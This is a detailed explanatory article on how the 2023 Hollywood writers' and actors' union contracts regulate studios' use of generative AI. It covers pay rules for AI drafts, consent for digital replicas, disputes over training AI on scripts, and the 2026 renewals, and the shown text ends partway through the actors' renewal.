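# Union contracts as AI governance: the 2023 Hollywood writers' and actors' agreements

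## What is the claim that union contracts can govern AI, and where did it come from?

In 2023 two Hollywood unions struck for months and won contracts that limit how film and television studios may use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), whose West and East branches represent US film and television writers, reached its deal in September, and SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors, background actors, voice performers and broadcasters, followed in November. Labour scholars, journalists and union officials took the settlements as evidence for the wider claim that collective bargaining can govern AI at work. Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and one or more employers that ends in a binding contract on pay and working conditions.

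The claim is that a union contract can set enforceable rules on an employer's use of AI, that the workers affected help write those rules, and that this can happen faster than a legislature can pass a law. The union usually enforces the rules through arbitration, in which a neutral third party makes a binding decision. A union that believes a studio has broken the contract can go to an arbitrator without waiting for a regulator to act. The rules bind only the employers that signed the contract, and only until it expires, so they reach less far than a law would.

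Part of the early appeal of union contracts was speed. In Notre Dame News' *AI's impact on the Hollywood labor market*, the film scholar Christine Becker pointed out that the Biden administration was still drafting federal guidelines on AI, so the industry would mostly be regulating itself. She said this was why the WGA had made limits on AI a key goal of its strike.

### How Hollywood bargains

Most US unions bargain with one company or one workplace at a time. The WGA, which represents about 11,500 writers, bargains with all the major studios at once. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates on behalf of more than 350 producers, including Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Warner Bros. Discovery. Setting terms for a whole industry is called sectoral bargaining. The two sides renegotiate their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), every three years.

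The MBA sets minimum pay, and successful writers negotiate for more. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) puts the minimum for an original screenplay at about $160,000 for a high-budget film and a little over half that for a low-budget one. It puts the minimum for a staff writer, the lowest rank in a television writers' room, at $4,362 a week. Writers also collect residuals, payments due when a studio reuses a film or episode, which support many of them between jobs. Pay, screen credit and residuals all attach to "literary material", the MBA's term for scripts, stories and other writing that earns a writer money and rights.

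This structure explains why a chatbot that wrote mediocre scripts could still alarm people. The minimum for rewriting a screenplay is just over a quarter of the minimum for writing an original one. Without any rule, a studio could have generated a bad first draft with software and paid a writer only the rewrite minimum to repair it. In television, a studio could have used the same method to replace a room of writers on weekly pay with one person hired for a few days. Danny Tolli, a co-executive producer, called the prospect "the Uber-fication of Hollywood".

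Writers were already getting less work and lower pay. Streaming services order shorter seasons than the old networks did and hire fewer writers for fewer weeks. Writers also earn less in residuals when a show stays on one streaming platform indefinitely. By the early 2020s, half of television writers were earning only the minimum, up from a third in 2013–14.

### The strikes of 2023

When the WGA's leaders began setting priorities at the end of 2022, AI was not on the list. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT. Leah Folta, a story editor, recalls in Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI’s impact on their careers* (2024) that only a fringe of the membership worried about AI, and that the concern sounded like science fiction. Within a few months writers had tried the software, and the union added AI to negotiations already under way.

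By 1 May 2023, the WGA had proposed three limits on AI, listed in its summary of the talks (WGA, 2023). The proposal would have barred AI from writing or rewriting literary material, barred AI output from counting as source material (the earlier work from which a writer adapts a script), and barred studios from training AI on writing that the MBA covered. The AMPTP rejected all three and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles* (Coyle, 2023) reports that the studios thought it too early to bargain over AI and wanted to leave it until 2026.

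The studios' refusal to discuss AI seems to have backfired. David Goodman, who co-chaired the union's negotiating committee, says its leaders had seen AI as a future risk that called for some early guardrails. When the studios would not discuss it, he says, writers began to suspect that the studios had plans for it. Goodman is not a neutral witness, but his account fits the sequence of events, in which AI was added to the agenda late and then became, in Coyle's words, "an existential rallying cry".

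The writers walked out on 2 May. SAG-AFTRA joined them in mid-July, the first time since 1960 that both groups had struck together, and production largely stopped. On 20 September four studio chief executives joined the talks in person, and within days the two sides had a deal. AI was among the last points they settled, CNN (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations. The writers' strike lasted 148 days. The union estimated that the contract was worth $233 million a year to writers, compared with the $86 million the studios had offered in May and the $429 million the union had asked for. Most of that money was unrelated to AI. The AI terms were part of a package that also covered pay, staffing and residuals, and nobody can say whether writers would have stayed out for five months over AI alone.

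Jahner (2023) reported in *Writers Guild AI Deal Pushes Studios Down New Copyright Path* that WGA members ratified the contract on 9 October. The vote was nearly unanimous.

The actors' strike lasted 118 days, and their contract passed by a much smaller margin. AI was the hardest-fought issue, according to *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over* (Dalton, 2023). Axios' *Hollywood strikes are a taste of AI labor battles to come* (2023) attributed the length of the strike to the union's AI demands and not to pay or streaming. This slightly oversimplifies, because Dalton reports that a dispute over a streaming fund also derailed the talks for a time. AI then became the main reason members gave for opposing the deal. The union's board approved the contract by 86%. In the members' vote, which closed on 5 December, 78% said yes on a turnout of just over 38%, so roughly three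 members in ten endorsed the contract. All 145,000 members could vote, although only about 60,000 worked under it. The actors Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine both cited AI as their reason for voting no. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, guessed that 99% would have voted yes without the AI question.

### Who drew the lesson

People were making the general argument before either agreement was reached. In July 2023, The Markup's *The Writers Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023) suggested that the strikes might produce the first union contracts with guardrails on AI, and that other industries would take notice. In August, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, with Austin Lentsch, made an economic argument for the idea in *The Hollywood Writers’ AI Fight Is Everyone’s Fight* (2023). They drew a parallel with early twentieth-century manufacturing, where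 they said workers shared in the gains from new machinery because the machines created new tasks and because workers had bargaining power. They argued that knowledge workers facing AI would need both.

The September deal gave supporters of this argument an example to cite. Adam Seth Litwin, who studies industrial relations at Cornell University, told Tech Brew (2023) that unions with the right strategy could win a say in how employers introduce AI, and that they should focus on shaping its use and sharing its benefits instead of resisting it outright. Eryk Salvaggio made a similar case in *What the WGA Contract Tells Us About Workers Navigating AI* (2023), treating the deal as a sign that society can choose how it applies a technology. An essay in DT Next, *Game changers Hollywood’s deal with WGA rewrites AI rules*, cited a precedent from the coal industry, where the mineworkers' union under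 John L. Lewis had encouraged the mechanisation of large mines and secured part of the returns for miners and retirees. On that reading, the writers applied an old method from heavy industry to office work.

The deal also had critics. The media executive Barry Diller said the writers had spent months on "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy think tank, made the opposite objection, that limits on productive tools lead to stagnation. Coyle reported both remarks within days of the deal, before critics or admirers could have seen how it worked in practice.

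### Kinder's case study

Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the fullest statement of the argument in April 2024. She interviewed six writers between November 2023 and January 2024 and combined their accounts with a history of the negotiations. This method suits her purpose of showing what the threat felt like and how the union responded. But it is limited because all six writers came from the union's side, and she spoke to them in the months after they had won.

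Kinder reads the deal as a decision to shape AI rather than ban it. Writers may use the software if they choose and the studio agrees, and a studio that gives a writer an AI draft must pay as if the writer had started from scratch. She infers that studios will then use AI when it improves a script, since it no longer saves them the writer's fee. Her reading fits the rules on writing well enough, but not the history of the demand over training, where the union asked for a ban and won only a reserved right to argue the point later.

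She draws five lessons for other unions. One is that the contract is a precedent and a blueprint. A union whose employer refuses to discuss AI can now point to an industry that did, and can borrow the contract's wording. The precedent is only persuasive, because one industry's contract does not bind employers in another.

She draws one lesson from the choice to shape the technology and another from a benefit she expects it to bring. Workers whose pay and credit are safe can feel free to experiment with AI, and may find uses that managers would miss. Her own evidence gives the guild's members the least reason to expect this benefit. She cites a 2023 paper by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who found that generative AI improved the work of less creative writers but had little measurable benefit for the most creative ones.

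Kinder also praises the union for acting early, before studios had started using AI on scripts. Jackie Penn, a television writer, told her that waiting for the next contract, three years later, "would have been too late". The last lesson concerns the time between negotiations, when the contract requires the studios to meet the union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of AI. The studios had offered meetings in May, but the union now goes into them with rules already in force.

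Kinder's claim is fairly careful. She writes that the contract proves that unions can bring employers to the table over AI, and the events of 2023 support this. But seven months into the contract, it was too early to know whether the resulting rules would govern what studios do.

### Six conditions, and how many belong to Hollywood

Kinder credits the win to six conditions. Some of them exist only in Hollywood, so unions elsewhere cannot count on them.

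Copyright is the clearest case. The US Copyright Office protects only works of human authorship, so a studio that let software write a script might be unable to stop others from copying it. This gave studios their own reason to keep human writers. Kinder says that few industries share this interest, and that workers in customer service, law, finance or programming will have a harder fight without it. A studio could arguably have met the requirement with one cheaply paid rewriter, so copyright better explains why the studios accepted a human author than why they agreed to pay that author in full.

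Other unions could reproduce some of the solidarity behind the writers' strike. Crew members, Teamsters, hotel workers and teachers all joined the picket lines, and Tolli remembers 300 nurses who rode a bus for four hours to march. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, offer a theoretical reason why such support matters. In their mathematical model, two movements fight a series of battles, and a side that splits into more factions is weaker in each one. Against a strong enough opponent, a movement has its best chance if it doesn't split at all, which means that workers whom AI threatens later must back those it threatens now. The model is an argument about incentives, not a test of what happened in Los Angeles. Most unions could not reproduce the actors' strike, in which a second union, whose members the studios also could not film without,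 struck the same employers in the same summer.

The public favoured the writers over the studios by 72% to 19% in a Gallup poll of August 2023. The writers were professional storytellers whose work millions of people watched, and Kinder counted more than 18,000 media stories about their strike. She notes that paralegals and call-centre workers have no such visibility. The public was also receptive to the writers' complaints about corporate profits, but this was part of a post-pandemic mood in 2023 that extended beyond Hollywood. Car workers, health workers and parcel drivers were also in dispute that year.

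The writers also had leverage, because studios could not yet make their shows without them. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of *BoJack Horseman*, said that studios choosing between writers and machines would pick the writers "because they know the machines aren't good enough to completely replace us right now". Workers in many trades could have said the same in 2023. But this leverage weakens as the software improves, and the contract was due for renewal in 2026.

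The sixth condition is hardship. An anonymous executive told the press that the studios meant to let the strike drag on until union members began to lose their homes, which gave the writers someone to unite against. Many writers had also learned to live on second jobs during years of irregular employment, an advantage that most salaried office workers lack.

Kinder's six conditions do not include sectoral bargaining, though they probably should. She mentions it later, when she observes that few other unions can negotiate with a whole industry at once. She calls the writers' success "something of a best-case scenario", with an effective union in a unionised industry in a union town. Her list also comes from a single victory, and without a comparable strike that failed, nobody can tell which conditions were necessary and which only helped.

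### How the argument has moved since

Kinder has shifted her emphasis towards the workers the thesis leaves out, though she has not withdrawn it. In October 2024 she and her colleagues Mark Muro and Xavier de Souza Briggs published a broader Brookings study, *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, which listed weak worker power among the reasons the country was unprepared. They described a "great mismatch", in which the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to have a union. In the July 2025 podcast *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table*, with Christy Hoffman and Puentes, Kinder said that more than 95% of workers in the most exposed jobs had no union, and she did not mention the writers' contract. Her guest Hoffman, who leads the international federation UNI Global Union, defended bargaining as the answer. Hoffman had helped negotiate a "new technology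 clause" at a jet engine factory in the early 1980s and thought much of its language was still relevant.

Briggs goes further in Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). He describes the screenwriters' contract as the most famous of a "few" such agreements, and lists wider bargaining over AI as one of eight possible measures, alongside tax reform, wealth funds and a shorter working week. He also treats new state laws on AI as support for the contracts, whereas the original argument presented contracts as a way to act without waiting for laws. Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* reported that Kinder was by then leaving Brookings to work on AI's "messy middle".

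Union officials have continued to make the stronger claim. In March 2026, Crabtree-Ireland told a workers' summit that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way for the regulation of AI technology", according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He was negotiating the actors' next contract at the time, so he had a strong interest in promoting collective bargaining.

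## What do the 2023 contracts require when a studio uses AI?

The wording of the 2023 contracts' AI terms is narrower in several places than the unions' summaries suggest. The WGA (2023) and the AMPTP added the writers' terms to the MBA as Article 72, in a memorandum of agreement dated 25 September 2023. Article 72 fills less than three pages, while the actors' terms fill about sixteen pages of SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023). Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and the WGA's successor agreement took effect on 2 May that year.

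### What a studio owes for an AI draft

Clause B of Article 72 provides that AI cannot be a "writer" under the MBA because it is not a person, so nothing it writes can be literary material. This rule alone would not have stopped a studio from paying a writer only the rewrite minimum to fix an AI draft.

Clause C of the writers' agreement applies when a studio gives a writer AI-produced text that nobody has published or exploited, and instructs the writer to base a script on it. The studio must tell the writer that AI produced the text. It cannot count the text as "assigned material", meaning a novel, story or treatment that the studio supplies and that lowers the writer's fee. It also cannot count the text as source material, which would affect the writer's screen credit.

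The clause also protects separated rights. According to WGA West's *Understanding Separated Rights* (2000), these are parts of the copyright that the MBA gives back to the author of an original story. In film they include the right to publish the script or stage it, payments for sequels, and a chance to buy back a script not produced within five years. A writer normally loses these rights when the studio supplies a story from outside the union's jurisdiction, unless the writer's new story is substantially different. Without clause C, a writer who worked from an AI-written plot outline could have lost all of them.

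In the contract's worked example, a studio gives Writer A an AI-produced screenplay, and no other material, to rewrite. The studio must pay Writer A at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts without assigned material. For a film costing $5 million or more, the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* lists a screenplay minimum of $95,951 and an extra sum of $21,328 from September 2023 to May 2024, for a total of $117,279. The minimum for a rewrite was $42,653.

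| How the studio gets its script | Minimum fee for the first human writer |
|---|---|
| The writer starts from nothing | $117,279 |
| The writer revises an AI draft, if the draft counted as a screenplay | $42,653 |
| The writer revises an AI draft under Article 72 | $117,279 |

The rule eliminates the $74,626 that the studio would otherwise have saved on the minimum fee by using the AI draft, and the studio still has to pay for the software. By the contract's last year, that saving would have been almost $80,000. (The $160,000 minimum for an original screenplay is higher because it also covers a treatment, a prose outline that the writer delivers before the script.) If the studio then hires Writer B to revise Writer A's version, it pays Writer B the ordinary rewrite fee, and Writer A keeps a first writer's claim to credit.

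In a second example of the same rule, a writer turns an AI-written story into a teleplay, and the studio must pay the writer for story and teleplay together. For a streaming film with a budget of $30 million or more, the WGA's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* gives a minimum of $65,587 for the teleplay alone and $100,000 for both.

These are minimums, and many screenwriters earn far more. WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* reports a median of $375,000 for deals that cover a first draft and further guaranteed steps, usually a rewrite. At the major studios and streaming services, the median is $550,000. A studio could offer a writer at that level less on the grounds that an AI draft has made the job smaller. Article 72 would not prevent this as long as the offer stayed above the minimum.

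### Who decides whether to use AI

No clause in the WGA agreement forbids a studio to generate a script with AI, although the union had asked for such a ban. The union's summary of the deal told members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but this is true only because the contract's definition of literary material excludes anything software writes. The summary also overstates the disclosure duty by saying that studios must disclose AI content in any material they give a writer. Under clause C, the duty arises only when the studio tells the writer to use AI text as the basis for a script. AI-written research notes would probably fall outside the duty, and so would AI images, because the clause covers only written material.

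Writers only partly control whether they use AI, although Kinder describes the choice as theirs. Under clause E, a studio cannot require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program that generates script text. It can require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism checker. Under clause D, a writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies. The studio can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright. If it agrees, the resulting script counts as the writer's own literary material, so the writer loses no pay or credit.

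Either the writer or the studio can block the writer's own use of AI software, but only the studio decides whether to bring an AI draft into the project. A writer who objects to working from one can turn down the job but has no other option under Article 72.

The writers' agreement does not settle whether scripts may be used to train AI. Clause F reserves both sides' legal rights, and gives as an example the WGA's right to argue that such training infringes rights that writers have kept. The union's summary mentions only the union's reservation, but the studios also remain free to argue the opposite.

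The twice-yearly meetings in clause G are held under confidentiality agreements, which may limit what the union can tell its members. The clause's last sentence may matter more for enforcement, because it preserves the union's right under federal labour law to demand information it needs to police Article 72. Without that information, the disclosure rule depends on the studio's honesty, since writers cannot easily tell whether software produced a draft.

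### Could a studio film a script that AI wrote?

Clause C takes effect only when AI text reaches a writer. A studio that films an AI script without hiring one never triggers it.

For most series, other parts of the contract limit a studio's ability to replace writers with AI. Under staffing rules that the WGA also won in 2023, a studio that orders a season must convene a writers' room unless one writer writes every episode. The room needs at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, and at least six for thirteen or more. These rules do not cover series for free, advertising-funded streaming services, and there are no equivalent rules for films.

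A film script usually changes during shooting, and a person who changes it may count as a writer. But under definitions in the 2020 MBA, which the WGA and the studios left in place, a director can alter dialogue and action without counting as a writer, provided that the plot and the relationships between characters do not change significantly. The television definitions include a promise not to use such exemptions to avoid hiring writers, but the film definitions do not. On paper, a studio could therefore film an AI script with a director's line changes and employ no writer. The main deterrent would be federal law, which makes the script's copyright doubtful, rather than the contract.

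In clause C, the studio agrees not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". The clause covers only unpublished text, so without this promise a studio could post an AI screenplay online, call it published material and then hire a writer at a lower rate. The union could also argue that filming a script exploits it, and that the promise therefore bars a film written entirely by AI. This argument looks weak, because "this provision" sets out what a studio owes a writer it has hired, and a studio that hires no writer has no such obligation to evade.

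Either way, the union would have to prove the studio's purpose. If a studio bought an AI-written novel that someone else had already published, clause C would probably not apply, and the writer who adapted it would earn $95,951 instead of $117,279.

### Consent to a digital replica

A studio can replace a writer without imitating anyone, but a digital replica of an actor is useful because audiences recognise the actor. SAG-AFTRA therefore built its rules around the actor's consent.

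The contract has two categories of replica for principal performers (actors who are not background actors). A studio makes an employment-based replica with the performer's physical participation, typically a scan, in connection with a job on a film or series. The studio owns the replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), but needs the performer's consent to use it. An independently created replica shows a recognisable performer whom the studio has not hired for that film. The performer might own such a replica and license it to the studio.

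A studio must give a performer 48 hours' notice before a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the performer is hired less than 48 hours ahead. The performer's written consent must stand out from the rest of the contract, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. Consent to use the resulting replica must also include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* assured members that an arbitrator would not accept a vague description, but it was written before any arbitrator had applied the clause.

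The union says a studio can refuse to hire a performer who declines to be scanned. It points out that studios already made scanning a condition of some jobs, and that performers now at least find out beforehand. This is better than a surprise scan on set, but an actor who needs the work has little choice about signing.

The rules for later projects protect performers better. When a studio hires a performer, it generally cannot get consent to use the replica in another film. It must later describe the new use, bargain separately for it and, in most cases, pay at least the minimum for a day performer (an actor hired by the day). As an exception, the studio can ask at hiring for consent to use the replica in named projects in a set, such as a trilogy, but that consent counts only if the studio also employs the performer on the later film or the performer has died.

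Consent also lasts through a strike. A studio can go ahead with a use that the performer agreed to before the walkout, but it cannot obtain new consent during the strike.

### Paying for the days a replica replaces

Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day at the day-performer minimum, then uses a digital replica in scenes that would have taken the actor four more days to shoot. The studio owes five days' pay and the same residuals as if the actor had worked all five days in person. If it called the actor in on a separate day for scanning, it would normally owe a sixth day's pay. The daily minimum rose by 7% in November 2023, 4% in July 2024 and 3.5% in July 2025, which also raised the minimum pay for each day of replica work.

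This removes most, but not all, of the studio's savings on wages. The studio must estimate in good faith and by objective criteria how many days the actor would have worked, but it can leave out overtime, meal penalties and the idle days between scenes for which it might have had to pay a live actor. It also avoids the other costs of having the actor on set.

In several cases, a studio owes a performer nothing extra for a replica's work in the production that employs them. One is when the performer's fee would have covered the work anyway. In the contract's own example, an actor with a major role in an hour-long television episode works three days, a replica does the equivalent of three more, and the studio owes no more money. The studio also owes nothing extra when it uses the replica in a scene that the actor performed in person. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations*,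 the lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto gives the example of *An American Pickle*, in which Seth Rogen plays both a grandfather and his grandson. If a replica had played one of them opposite the real Rogen, he would have earned nothing extra for it.

Schedule F covers performers whose fee for a film exceeds a set threshold. They get no additional pay for being scanned or for the use of their replica, though the studio still needs their consent. Independently created replicas have no minimum rate, so the performer has to negotiate the price.

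### Changes that need no consent

A studio also needs consent to alter a performance it has already recorded, but the exceptions are broad. It can edit without consent for purposes such as timing, continuity, cosmetics and "an adjustment in dialogue", and it can change an actor's voice and lip movements to dub a film into another language. It also needs no consent for an independently created replica if the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, would protect the use, as in satire or a docudrama.

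The least clear exception, which applies to both replicas and alterations, lets a studio proceed without consent if the footage or sound "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The word "remains" suggests small changes to existing footage. But a studio could cite "scripted" and "and/or" to argue that it can use a replica to create a scene the actor never performed, if the scene follows the script. The union reads the exception much more narrowly, and only an arbitrator could settle the question. Even under its own reading, the studio would owe the actor for the days of work the replica replaced.

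### Background actors

The notice and consent rules for background actors are similar, but the pay rules differ. A studio pays for the time spent scanning and owes nothing more when it puts the replica in the background of the same film. If it uses the replica in a principal role, it must pay the minimum for a principal performer, plus any residuals. If it alters a background actor's lips so that the actor appears to speak a line, it must raise the actor's pay to that of a day performer.

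The SAG-AFTRA contract bans some uses of background actors' replicas outright, rather than charging the studio for each day of work a replica replaces. A studio cannot use a background actor's replica to avoid hiring that actor. It also must hire a set number of background actors for a scene on union terms, and it cannot count replicas toward that number. Above that number it has more freedom, and these limits do not apply to "tiling", the older technique of copying filmed extras to enlarge a crowd. SAG-AFTRA therefore obtained something closer to a prohibition for background actors, who have the least bargaining power, than it did for its stars.

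### Synthetic performers

A synthetic performer looks like a real person but not like anyone in particular, so the studio has no individual to ask for consent. Instead, if a studio wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role for which it would otherwise have hired an actor, it must notify SAG-AFTRA and give it an opportunity to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union's rights are weaker than an individual's right to consent, because the studio does not have to reach an agreement and the words "if any" allow for a payment of zero.

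Another gap in the definition is that it excludes any character with a human voice. A studio that hired a voice actor for a computer-generated body would have to employ that actor on union terms, but would not have to notify the union about the body. A separate rule covers prompts that name an actor and one of the actor's facial features (eyes, nose, mouth or ears). If the resulting face has a recognisable copy of that feature, the studio needs the actor's consent and must bargain over the use.

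SAG-AFTRA gave members two reasons for not banning AI outright: it could not control companies with which it had no contract, and federal law limited what it could demand. US law requires an employer to negotiate over mandatory subjects of bargaining, such as wages and hours, if the union asks. Other lawful subjects are permissive, and the employer can decline to discuss them. SAG-AFTRA said that AI involved both kinds of subject and that the line between them was unclear. This helps to explain why the studios could resist a ban, although the law allowed them to agree to one.

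On training, the studios promised only to meet regularly to discuss payment, "if any", for using members' recorded performances to train AI that creates synthetic performers.

### Price and consent

The contracts also differ in what an arbitrator can do about a breach. SAG-AFTRA's AI sections limit remedies to money, so an arbitrator could not order a studio to cut a scene or withdraw a film. A studio that valued the scene more than the likely damages could keep it. Article 72 of the MBA has no such limit. Under the MBA's general rules, an arbitrator in a credit dispute can order a studio to redo a film's titles, and the WGA can tell members to stop working for a studio that defies an award.

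Article 72 of the writers' agreement relies mainly on pay rules. Once a studio hires a writer, it cannot use an AI draft to reduce the minimum fee, and the union does not have to prove a motive or negotiate each case. The weakness is that the writer has no say over whether the studio uses the draft. The SAG-AFTRA agreement gives performers the right to consent to the use of their replicas, and requires the studio to pay a day performer close to the wage that the replica replaces. The right to consent protects performers less if they cannot afford to lose the job.

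Both approaches depend on the studio needing a particular person. Article 72 requires no payment for a film script that never reaches a writer, and a studio that uses a synthetic performer owes only what the union can negotiate. When SAG-AFTRA explained the deal to its members, it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers and had not yet decided who would receive the money if a studio paid for one.

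## Have the protections worked, and what changed in 2026?

The actors who opposed the 2023 deal had specific complaints about its AI terms, and their union tried to address some of those complaints in the 2026 renewal.

### The objections of 2023

Justine Bateman, the actor and filmmaker who advised SAG-AFTRA on AI, wanted the contract to bar synthetic performers. The day before the two sides reached a deal, she posted a list of minimum terms (reproduced in Davis, 2023, *Justine Bateman Lays Out AI Protections Needed to End Strike*). Under her terms, only a human could play a human character. A studio could not scan background actors. It could scan other actors only for the current film, and use the replica only where the actor would otherwise be "in mortal danger". Bateman pointed out that the writers and directors had already won language defining a writer and a director as human, and she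 thought no union should negotiate its own members' replacement.

After Justine Bateman read the agreement, her biggest concern was that it allowed "AI Objects resembling humans", according to The Mary Sue's *Justine Bateman Still Has Concerns About the AMPTP’s AI Provisions*. She said members should approve it only "if they don't want to work anymore", and complained that the union's leaders had not taken her guidance, as TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions* reported. SAG-AFTRA answered that it had consulted many experts and that they disagreed about the best approach.

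Matthew Modine was one of nine members of the 75-person board who voted against the deal, according to TheWrap. He attacked its consent rules in a statement quoted by Dalton, writing, "Consent is surrender." Another board member, Shaan Sharma, told the Los Angeles Times that consent at the time of hiring is "coercion" because an actor who has to accept a scan to get a job has no real choice (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*).

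SAG-AFTRA gave its members different answers about whether a studio could require a scan and who would own the replica. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, wrote that "Consent may never be demanded" and that a production company never owns a performer's replica, in a post reprinted in Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA General Counsel on AI Issues; Voting Ends December 5th*. But in its FAQs, which are closer to the contract, SAG-AFTRA conceded that a studio could turn away a performer who refused a scan, and that the studio would own the replica.

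Bennett's better argument was that studios had claimed before the deal that they could copy a performer without asking, and a "no" vote would have let them continue. SAG-AFTRA made a similar argument about synthetic performers, saying that without the duty to notify the union and bargain, studios "would have been free" to replace all actors with them. This is a good reason to prefer the clause to no clause, but it doesn't address Modine's view that the negotiators should go back and ask for more.

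Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the union could not have stopped AI however long it stayed on strike, and that a longer strike would not have increased its leverage, the Los Angeles Times reported. Nobody can check this, because the strike ended. Later events could test the argument made by Fran Drescher, then the union's president, that the union should get as much language into the contract as it could, because otherwise there would be "nowhere to start to build" at the next negotiation.

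### What is known about 2023 to 2026

WGA officials met individually with every major studio under the contract's provision for twice-yearly meetings. By 2025 they had seen no evidence that the studios were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material, according to *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments*, an article in the union's magazine, Written By.

This is mildly encouraging, but the WGA had limited means of checking, because it relies on what studios disclose and what writers notice and report. Even if no studio used AI drafts, Article 72 may not be the reason. Doubts about copyright gave studios a separate motive to avoid them, and the software may not yet have written well enough to be useful.

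Written By describes one unwelcome use of AI, the automatic transcription of pitch meetings on Zoom. The union tells writers to refuse it, because a transcript gives the studio a written version of the pitch that it hasn't paid for. Article 72 has no specific rule about transcription, an example of how a contract can miss a use its negotiators did not anticipate.

There is little public evidence on enforcement. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page updated on 13 November 2026, lists letters, court briefs, submissions to regulators and endorsements of bills since 2023, but no grievance or arbitration against a studio. The list covers policy work, so it could easily omit grievances, which unions and employers often settle privately. It therefore doesn't show whether the WGA has had no breach to pursue or has pursued one without announcing it.

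The 2023 clause on synthetic performers may have had almost nothing to regulate. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources described the use of such performers as still hypothetical during the 2026 talks.

### Why job losses do not settle the question

Writers have lost work since 2023, but that is weak evidence about whether the AI terms have worked. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the WGA says that an industry contraction has reduced the number of jobs and left more writers relying on health coverage they earned in earlier years. The summary gives no job counts and does not attribute the losses to AI.

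When the streaming boom ended and studios ordered fewer productions, they needed fewer writers whether or not they used AI. If a streaming service cuts its orders from twelve series to eight, the writers of the other four lose their jobs even though the service has complied fully with Article 72. Steady employment would not have proved that the rules worked either. To separate the effect of the AI terms from that of the slump, a researcher would need a comparable group of writers who faced the same fall in production without Article 72.

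### The dispute over training on scripts

Since 2023, the WGA has complained most loudly about AI companies training their models on members' scripts. It calls this theft, but the studios own most of the copyright, so they are in the best position to sue. On 11 December 2024 the union wrote to the chief executives of Disney, Netflix, Sony, Amazon MGM, NBCUniversal, Paramount Global and Warner Bros. Discovery, urging them to act or, in Written By's words, to "come off the sidelines". The union has also supported other copyright owners in court. In October 2026 it joined two briefs backing *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the WGA.

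Writers and studios share an interest in stopping unlicensed training, but their interests differ over who gets the money from licensing. A studio that establishes its right to charge for scripts can sell a licence and keep the money. A new paragraph in Article 72 of the 2026 contract lets the WGA ask for a share.

Under the memorandum of agreement, WGA (2026), a studio must notify the union in writing if it grants a licence to train AI on scripts that the MBA covers. The duty applies only if all of the following are true:

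- the licence goes to a company unaffiliated with the studio;
- the studio receives payment for it;
- the AI system is commercially available to the public;
- the purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

Under this paragraph, a studio does not have to notify the union if it trains its own model on its scripts or licenses them for a private tool. It also does not require the studio to notify the union before signing a licence. If the union asks, the studio must meet with it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. The union cannot veto the licence, and the studio does not have to pay writers.

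The WGA's summaries again make the terms sound broader than they are. One says the duty covers licences for films and shows based on members' scripts, but the new paragraph mentions only "literary material". Another, on the union's AI page, could lead a reader to think the notice must include payment for writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the change more accurately, saying that licensing scripts would become "slightly more onerous".

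### The writers' renewal

The new paragraph on licences was the only substantive AI gain in the writers' 2026 agreement. The two sides reached the agreement on 4 April, four weeks before the old contract expired, and members ratified it on 24 April. It runs until 1 May 2030.

Health insurance was a bigger priority. The WGA expects the deal to add at least $321 million in contributions to its health fund, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Most minimum fees rise by only 1.5% in the first year and by 3% in each of the next three.

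The WGA kept all its 2023 AI protections, and therefore their gaps too.

A new minimum fee elsewhere in the contract may help slightly. Studios must pay at least $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite" of a high-budget film, in which the studio directs a writer to replace all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. This is more than the ordinary rewrite minimum, so a studio that passed off an AI draft as human work and hired someone to redo it would save less. But the higher minimum applies only if the writer's contract calls the job a page-one rewrite, and a studio that was already hiding the draft's origin could leave the phrase out.

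### The actors' renewal

SAG-AFTRA gained considerably more on AI. It began talks in February 2026, paused them while the studios negotiated with the writers, and reached a deal on 2 May (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*). Members ratified it on 4 June with 91.42% in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026).

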